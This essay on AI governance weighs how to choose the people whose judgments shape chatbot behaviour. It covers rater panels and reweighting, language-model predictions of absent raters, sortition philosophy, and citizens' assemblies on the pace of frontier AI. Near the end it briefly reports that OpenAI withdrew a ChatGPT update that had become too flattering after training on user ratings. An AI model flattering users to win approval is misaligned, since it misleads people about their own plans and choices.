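NORC limits invitations to avoid tiring its members, who receive two or three surveys a month on average. Sixty comparisons in a month is a heavier load, and a full-time rater's load is heavier still. To check for fatigue, the developer could show raters some items twice and see whether they contradict themselves more often towards the end of a session.

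Some turnover is unavoidable, and NORC stops routinely inviting members who have been on the panel for at least a year, have answered nothing for six months and have ignored their last ten invitations. Randomly recruited members seem to stay longer than volunteers. In the health study, 82% of the KnowledgePanel members invited to a second survey after six months completed it, compared with 43% on Mechanical Turk. Some turnover may also be desirable, because a person who has compared thousands of answers is no longer an ordinary member of the public. Fixed terms, with a new draw every few months, would replace both inactive members and those with too much practice, but the developer would have to pay for recruitment each time.

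A panel also needs personal data, since nobody can check quotas for religion or politics without asking raters about both. Saakyan and colleagues warn that the more facts a dataset records about its raters, the easier they are to identify. A developer could follow the arrangement in the health study, where only Ipsos knew who the KnowledgePanel members were and the researchers received answers without names. The developer should also avoid publishing rare combinations of traits.

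### Reweighting existing raters

A developer could avoid most of this by giving more weight to underrepresented people in its existing pool, as PAIR and the Soft Panel do, but a few people may then have to represent many. In the health study, Herman and colleagues had 5,775 Mechanical Turk workers after removing everyone who claimed an invented illness. Only 18 of them (0.3%) hadn't finished high school, compared with 9.6% of US adults. To come close to that share, the researchers had to count each of the 18 about 30 times, as if there were 540 of them. The largest weight they needed for KnowledgePanel was 2.8.

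The weighted Mechanical Turk sample closely matched the country on age, gender, race, education, income and region, but not on everything else. In that sample, 29% of people had at some time been told they had depression, compared with 20% in the weighted KnowledgePanel sample and 18.4% in national estimates. For anxiety, though, Mechanical Turk was closer to the national figure than the randomly recruited KnowledgePanel. Before weighting, more than half of the correlations between education and health measures on Mechanical Turk ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Less educated people who do online tasks for money may be unlike other less educated people, and counting each of them 30 times would magnify the difference.

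Raynes and Marlar (2026), of Gallup, say there is extensive evidence that randomly recruited panels tend to produce better data than volunteer ones but cost more. Reweighting is still worth doing if a pool has a reasonable number of people from every group. If it has 18 people from a group of millions, recruiting another 100 would be a better use of money.

### Predicting the missing raters

A cheaper option is to have a language model predict what absent groups would say. Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, using survey data from the 2017 German election. They trained models on the survey answers and votes of one unrepresentative group, then used the models to predict the votes of a random sample of everyone surveyed. When the training group was students or residents of the state of Thuringia, small language models trained this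 way generally predicted votes better than standard statistical methods or language models without this training. They lost this advantage when the training group was unemployed people, who made up only 2% of the survey.

Even the successful predictions had noticeable errors. In the Thuringia test, the trained models overestimated support for the Christian Democrats and underestimated support for the Greens, much as the statistical methods did. The predictions also got worse when the researchers removed people's party identification, the strongest predictor of their vote. A developer predicting how an absent group would rate a new kind of chatbot answer may have no predictor that strong.

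Knowing some of a person's answers helps in predicting the others. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, gave three recent models some of each person's survey answers and had the models predict the rest. On attitudes to self-driving cars, the models did better than a simple program that chose the answer worded most like one the person had already given. On small electric vehicles, with only 20% of the answers known, they did no better than the program. The self-driving survey was publicly available, so the models might have been trained on its data.

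Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could predict the majority safety rating in each of their four cultural quadrants. On D3, the only dataset in the test with ratings from all four, no model consistently did better than always answering "unsafe". In two quadrants, every model did about as well as that baseline or worse. A developer who relied on such predictions would have data that looked culturally diverse but didn't reflect what people in those places think.

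The models were more useful for choosing which items to show people. Saakyan and colleagues trained one to distinguish items that every quadrant considered safe from items that only one quadrant considered unsafe. It had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with about 0.67 for flagging everything. That is a small gain, but a developer with money for 15,000 human judgments could use such a model to direct more of them to items likely to divide people. The developer should still choose some items at random to find disagreements that the model fails to predict.

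## Should randomly chosen lay people shape AI behaviour?

A developer could afford to draw a panel by lot for some purposes, such as checking an AI judge or settling disputed rules. It is harder to say why anyone else should accept the panel's decisions. Political philosophers have argued for years about whether randomly chosen citizens should hold public power, and most of their arguments apply to AI raters too.

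### What a lottery keeps out

The political theorist Peter Stone values lotteries because they ignore reasons, which he calls the "sanitizing effect". A manager who picks raters can favour people who already like the product, but a random draw can't. A draw also ignores good reasons for choosing someone, such as knowledge or care. According to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone therefore recommends a lottery only when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

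By that test, a lottery is a poor way to choose people to check drug doses, because medical knowledge is a good reason to prefer some people over others. It is a much better way to choose people to decide whether a chatbot should give its opinion on abortion. No qualification makes someone the right person to decide that, and a company would be tempted to pick people who agree with it.

Lotteries also give people equal chances. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone explain in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* that the citizens of ancient Athens saw public office as a good to which they all had an equal claim, and a lottery is a fair way to divide such a good. Few people today feel entitled to public office, let alone to rate chatbot answers. Delannoi and colleagues think lotteries contribute most by preventing corruption, so they would use randomly chosen citizens to guard the political process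 rather than to make policy.

Equal chances may not be enough to satisfy those who miss out. Spiekermann (2022) argues in *Good reasons for losers* that the losers of a lottery are owed a true statement that they could easily have won. A developer that draws lots among its existing raters can truthfully say this to the raters it passes over, but not to the rest of the public, who had no chance of being drawn.

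A lottery stops a company from choosing who sits on a panel, but the company could still win over panel members afterwards, for example by hinting at paid work. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* makes a similar point about legislators chosen by lot, whom a business could reward with well-paid jobs when they leave office. Rules can reduce that danger, but the same rules could protect elected legislators, so they aren't a reason to prefer a lottery. Likewise, a company that promised not to hire its panel members could make the same promise about raters it had chosen by hand.

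### Whether a panel can represent everyone else

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace elected legislatures with assemblies chosen by lot. *Alexander Guerrero* (2014), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, quotes his description of the members as "better-informed versions of ourselves". They would come from backgrounds like ours but have time to study a subject and discuss it. They would also have a wider range of views than politicians and wouldn't need to raise money for an election.

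Some evidence suggests that the public finds this persuasive. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Cristina Lafont, cites a study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, which found that people trust citizens' panels because the members are like them.

Delannoi and colleagues say the likeness depends on two conditions: the group should ideally have several hundred members, and organisers must draw it from the entire population, without asking for volunteers or letting people opt out. A panel of 145 paid volunteers meets neither condition. Even if everyone invited took part, support for a rule on a panel of that size could differ from the public's by about eight percentage points either way, so a vote of 55% to 45% wouldn't show which side had the majority among the public.

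Lafont's objection would apply even to a perfect sample. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) says that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect a decision-maker to decide as they would if they had the relevant information. Her example is a voter who chooses a candidate by tossing a coin. The voter may have good reason to think both candidates are honest and capable, but still doesn't know whether the winner shares her interests and values. Lafont argues that consent doesn't solve the problem, because citizens who let a dictator make every political decision don't live in a democracy, even if they can withdraw their permission later.

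Accepting a random panel's decision may not be entirely blind, because a person can have some reason to expect to agree with it. Suppose 60% of the public would support a rule after hearing the arguments, and the panel decides by majority. Someone who knows nothing about how her views compare with other people's has a 60% chance of agreeing with the result. But a member of a small religious group may know that most people find jokes about her religion harmless. She has good reason to expect the panel to decide against her, and she can't vote its members out. Lafont holds that the majority owes people like her a justification that takes their concerns seriously, but a set of ratings contains no justifications.

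Discussion makes the panel better informed, but Lafont worries that members who have heard experts and argued with each other no longer think like the people they are supposed to represent. Raters who work alone avoid this problem, but they lack the information that gave Guerrero reason to trust the group. A developer has to decide whether information or representativeness matters more for the question at hand.

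For these reasons, Lafont would rather have panels advise the public than make binding decisions, while Lee's *Empowered Mini-Publics* defends giving them power. An advisory panel on AI could publish its arguments, which voters, journalists and legislators could use to pressure the company.

Lafont's objection also applies to the way companies make these decisions now. Users can't vote out the staff who write a model's rules, just as they couldn't vote out a panel. Users have some influence because they can switch to another company's model, but a job applicant can't choose which model an employer uses to summarise their letter.

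### An assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants citizens to decide the pace of frontier AI, a much larger question than how a chatbot should answer. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, June 2023) made a general case for random selection in governing AI. Her latest proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

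The proposal followed a public appeal on 12 September 2026 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the rate at which AI models improve. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Landemore and Tang doubt that agreement is enough, because each company fears that its rivals will race ahead, and the United States and China fear the same of each other.

They compare the situation to a **stag hunt**, from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. All the hunters prefer the stag, and one settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others. An invented example with five companies shows how the decision to slow down depends on trust. Each company gains 4 if all five slow down, 2 if it races, and nothing if it slows down while another races. If a company thinks each of its four rivals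 is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that they all will is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Slowing down is then worth 2.6 on average, more than the 2 from racing. If each rival is only 80% likely to slow down, the chance falls to 41% and the average value to 1.6, so the company races.

Landemore and Tang conclude that companies need assurance about each other more than they need a world government to force them. That assurance requires someone to verify what each company is doing and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators the companies engage, who apply the companies' own risk thresholds. A randomly chosen assembly has an advantage as a witness because neither a company nor a government can choose its members.

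The argument depends on the value of winning the race. If a company that raced alone would gain 6 instead of 2, it would race even if it were certain the others would hold back, so trust would not help. Landemore and Tang think a lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump seems to disagree. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly could influence a government that holds this view only by changing its mind or making racing more politically damaging.

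### Who controls an open-ended question

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg objects that organisers can easily steer a group of ordinary citizens when its task is broad. He accepts that most people can handle complex political questions in the right conditions, but argues that writing laws means weighing many policies against one another, which takes years to learn. Newcomers would depend on whoever set the agenda and supplied the information. The more power the assembly had, the harder businesses and other interests would try to influence its staff.

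Before members of an assembly could vote on the pace of AI, someone would have to explain how to measure progress, which models count, and what medical progress or jobs would be lost in a slowdown. Each explanation would affect the vote. Explanations would also affect an assembly that writes a constitution for a chatbot, but they would affect raters who compare two answers less, because the raters' task is narrow.

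Bagg's alternative is the citizen oversight jury, which would hear a case for a few days or weeks and answer one yes-or-no question about whether officials had favoured a private interest over the public's. Advocates for each side would present the evidence openly, so jurors wouldn't rely on a supposedly neutral organiser. Service would be compulsory to avoid the bias of relying on volunteers.

This model could make Landemore and Tang's assembly more practical. Citizens could decide whether a particular company had broken a limit it had agreed to, rather than how fast AI should develop. Independent evaluators would argue that it had, and the company would defend itself. The citizens' task would be close to the witness's job in the stag hunt, and organisers would have much less room to influence the answer. But somebody else would still have to set the limit. Bagg also admits that any new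 body with a veto can obstruct useful change, which here could include a safer AI model.

### Can lay people judge specialised answers?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that fairness can't be the only source of a decision's authority. A coin toss is perfectly fair, but nobody would accept a criminal verdict reached that way. Estlund thinks people should accept jury verdicts partly because juries tend to find the truth. But he doesn't conclude that experts should rule, because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

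A random panel can claim this kind of authority only if its members are reasonably good at the task. Lever (2023) questions whether lotteries produce better decisions than elections, and for AI raters the answer depends on the subject. Pooling judgments helps only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If a common but mistaken belief about a medicine leaves each rater with an independent 40% chance of being right, the majority of a 15-person panel will be right just 21% of the time. Enlarging the panel to 101 such raters makes a wrong majority more likely, reducing that figure to about 2%.

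Courts once chose jurors with specialist knowledge to help decide specialised questions. In 14th-century London, cooks and fishmongers sat on a jury that tried a man accused of selling bad food. In the 18th century, the English judge Lord Mansfield relied on juries of merchants to tell him how traders understood their contracts. These **special juries** supplied knowledge that the judge lacked, much as doctors do when they rate an AI's medical answers.

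By the 19th century, special jurors in England had come to qualify largely by rank and property, which are poor evidence that someone understands a technical dispute. Parliament abolished most special juries in 1949 and the last of them, in the City of London, in 1971.

New York had a similar system of special juries, known as "blue ribbon" juries. Officials interviewed people on the ordinary jury list and chose those they considered suited to important or difficult cases. In *Fay v. New York* (1947), two union officials convicted of extortion complained that this method had kept manual workers off their jury. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four, and New York abolished the special juries in 1965.

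A data company that recruits "expert" raters could repeat this mistake. A pharmacist's licence is relevant to a question about medicines, but a general preference for graduates is more like the English property test. Of the raters Oxford Economics surveyed for Scale AI, 84% had a degree. A developer should use an ordinary panel unless it can name the knowledge a task requires.

Research on ordinary jurors gives some grounds for confidence. Bagg considers claims that they can't assess expert testimony "overstated at best". In the survey of about 3,500 trials, judges agreed with 78% of verdicts, and they disagreed no more often when the evidence was hard to understand than when it was easy. This suggests jurors didn't simply fail to understand the difficult cases, but it doesn't prove they were right, since judges aren't scientists either.

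Jurors seem to rely more on an expert's credentials when they can't follow the testimony. In a 1996 experiment by Joel Cooper and colleagues, mock jurors heard scientific testimony in either simple or complex language. The expert's credentials made a difference only when the language was complex. Raters who can't follow a chatbot's answers may similarly prefer the one that sounds more authoritative.

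The debate experiment whose judges earned $35 an hour suggests that ordinary raters would judge specialised answers better if they heard the arguments for and against them. The judges answered questions about stories they had not been allowed to read. They were right 60% of the time without help, and 88% of the time when two AI models that had read the story argued for opposing answers and quoted passages as evidence. Each question could be settled from the text, so the result may not hold for medicine, where two advocates can each cite a plausible study.

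### What gives a jury its authority

Random selection is a small part of what makes people accept a verdict. The law defines the question and the standard of proof. A judge with no stake in the result controls the evidence, and both parties can challenge it. A higher court can correct serious mistakes, and the losing side has to comply.

A company that runs its own panel writes the questions, chooses what members read, counts the votes and decides whether to act on them. Participants in OpenAI's Model Spec survey had nobody to appeal to when the company rejected some of the changes they had favoured.

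Companies can also lose interest in consulting the public. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay, Landemore describes advising OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* programme, which in 2023 funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting the public. Landemore says the programme never led to anything close to what a company of OpenAI's reach could support. Anthropic trained a model on principles from the public in 2023, but for the constitution it published in January 2026 it relied on a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

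Other institutions also overrule ordinary citizens. A judge can set aside a guilty verdict if the evidence was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict. But the judge has to apply a legal test and doesn't profit from the result, whereas a company that overrules its panel may be protecting its sales.

A company could supply some of the missing parts voluntarily. It could pay advocates for each side, let an outside body write the questions, and promise in advance to adopt the result or publish its reasons for refusing within 30 days. An independent reviewer could then judge whether those reasons were good enough. This would make the panel a more serious institution, but unless a contract or a law prevented it, the company could still end the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

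### Keeping responsibility with the company

The "responsibility laundering" that Coyne warns about matters most when a model harms someone. A company could then pass part of the blame to raters it had presented as independent but had selected and corrected so that they reproduced its own views.

Responsibility can become unclear even if the company is honest. Suppose a random panel votes to let a chatbot give fasting schedules, and a user with an eating disorder is badly hurt. The panel members followed the procedure, earned $140 each and have no further role. The company says it respected the public's decision. Coyne calls this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" and considers it a reason to leave some decisions with developers. Another solution is to keep the company legally liable for its products whatever a panel recommends. It would then have good reason to refuse a dangerous recommendation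 and explain why.

Coyne's main advice is to split the task according to what would make an answer correct. Questions of fact require knowledgeable people, and questions about what a community finds offensive require a good picture of its views. Coyne thinks either the designers or a representative panel could decide questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and that no fact or shared custom settles.

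A company has some right to decide how its own product speaks, which favours leaving matters of style to the designers, but the need for public legitimacy favours using the panel for high-impact decisions.

A single label such as "harmless" or "helpful" mixes these kinds of question. An answer about fasting may be medically accurate, offensive in tone and risky for some readers. If one rater gives it a single score, nobody can tell which of these the score reflects. Coyne would collect separate judgments from suitable people and train on each. This requires more computing, and the developer must still decide how much each judgment counts. Coyne suggests asking in the same way who should make that decision, but somebody has to start the process, and at present the company does.

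### Which public?

A developer with users worldwide still has to choose which community its panel should represent. Lafont's essay touches on two principles that philosophers use to decide who should have a say. Under the **all-subjected** principle, everyone who has to obey a decision should have a say. Under the **all-affected** principle, everyone whose interests the decision affects should have one, which is usually a much larger group. A chatbot's users are subject to its rules, but it also affects people who never use it.

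Drawing raters from a model's users instead of the whole population can reverse a result. Suppose a company asks people in two countries whether its model should criticise religious leaders. Country A has 300 million people, of whom 150 million use the model, and 70% of its people say yes. Country B has 1.4 billion people, of whom 100 million use it, and 30% of its people say yes. If users have the same views as other people in their country, 54% of users across the two countries would say yes, compared with 37% of the whole population.

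| Who counts | Share saying yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 37% | No |
| Users equally | 54% | Yes |
| Each country equally | 50% | Tie |
| Each country for itself | 70% in A, 30% in B | Yes in A, no in B |

AI companies can easily sample their own users. Landemore's August essay proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through chatbots, because governments have no comparable way to reach people. Anthropic, for example, used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But even ChatGPT, with a billion users a month, reaches only about one person in eight. Landemore accepts that the results would have limited legitimacy and proposes correcting them later, first through online discussions and then through national assemblies leading to a global one.

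Having AI models summarise the answers introduces another bias. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared the apparent values of 25 models with survey responses from 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any of the societies surveyed. If such models condensed the world's opinions into a single document, they could remove the differences that the consultation was meant to find.

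Letting each country decide works well for many questions, including manners, local politics and what counts as offensive. It becomes dangerous when a majority wants the model to work against a minority, for example by refusing to give gay people health advice, so a worldwide set of basic protections should limit what national panels can decide. Questions whose consequences cross borders, such as whether a model may help someone design a pathogen, also need a worldwide answer.

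No institution is clearly entitled to organise a global panel. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, describes two bodies that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025, a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens' assemblies to be part of international governance, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, wrote that organisers were setting up a separate global assembly, initially focused on climate change, and argued that it could bring the public into decisions on AI.

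### Four questions and who should answer them

The table applies these arguments to four decisions about a chatbot.

| Question | Who should decide | What others should do |
|---|---|---|
| What is the highest safe daily dose of a common painkiller? | Doctors and pharmacists | Lay readers check that they understand the answer |
| Should the chatbot give an opinion on abortion when asked? | A random panel in the country concerned | Experts check any factual claims |
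| Should it sound cheerful or neutral? | Each user, starting from the company's default | Researchers check whether a popular tone misleads people |
| How much help may it give with a dangerous pathogen? | Officials who answer to voters | A citizens' assembly sets the acceptable risk and later reviews what officials did |

**The medical fact.** The safe dose doesn't depend on public opinion, and a lay majority that shares a misconception will get it wrong. The best argument for including other people is that experts have blind spots. Patients may know about side effects that doctors dismiss, and a doctor who rejects an answer may be objecting to the risk rather than to an error. The developer can address this by dividing the question further. Pharmacists would check the dose, patients would report problems they had experienced, and lay readers would read the answer and say how many tablets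 they could take in a day. If one in ten lay readers gave a dangerous number, the answer would need rewriting even though it was accurate.

People who agree on the facts still disagree about abortion, and a company has no special standing to decide how a widely used source of information should treat it. Drawing a panel by lot keeps the company's preferences out of the selection. If a panel of 145 splits anywhere between about 42% and 58%, the result is too close to establish what the public wants, so the model could explain the main positions.

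Coyne would also let a panel decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but thinks that refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. That seems to give the panel too much power. A majority may reasonably decide that a chatbot shouldn't give opinions, but it shouldn't be able to stop the chatbot from stating a well-established fact.

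The most serious objection to a panel on political answers is that it could threaten free speech. A newspaper doesn't let a random group of citizens decide its editorials, and a law that forced AI companies to obey such a group would let the state regulate political speech through it. A voluntary commitment by the company avoids that danger but is easier to abandon. The case for a panel is stronger when a few companies supply most of the chatbots people use, because users who dislike one company's policy then have few alternatives.

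A chatbot's tone doesn't require a collective decision, because one person's choice of a cheerful chatbot doesn't stop another from choosing a neutral one. Coyne would leave style mainly to designers, because it is their product and no one else has a moral claim to be consulted. He adds that raters may know more than designers about what customers want. The company can therefore set a default tone and let users change it.

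But users' choices aren't always good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. People may enjoy hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant. When tone affects whether an answer is honest, it is more than a matter of taste, and the company should test how tone affects users' decisions as well as whether they like it.

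A safety limit on a model's help with pathogens protects people who never use the model, so users shouldn't be able to switch it off. Setting the limit requires secret information, and an emergency may leave no time to assemble a panel. The public also needs somebody to hold responsible if the limit fails. Elected officials and the regulators who report to them can lose their jobs, but a panel will already have disbanded. Officials will need technical evidence from outside the companies, and *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will help to supply it. From January 2028, developers that make the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries.

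*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a blog post from August 2026, recommends assemblies for deciding how much risk a society will accept and for reviewing, after an incident, whether institutions acted properly. It leaves the technical diagnosis to specialists. In an emergency, officials would act quickly within limits that an assembly had helped set beforehand. One of Bagg's oversight juries could conduct the later review, with a narrow question and an advocate for each side.

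The strongest opposing argument is that officials may ignore the danger or the public. Hendrix reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, while the Trump administration rejected a slowdown. The pollsters worded their questions differently, and poll answers are not considered judgments about tradeoffs. But the gap is wide enough to explain why Landemore and Tang want an assembly that doesn't depend on any government. Such an assembly could expose officials who had failed to act, but it couldn't make them enforce a limit. If it set a limit that proved too weak, voters couldn't remove the assembly.
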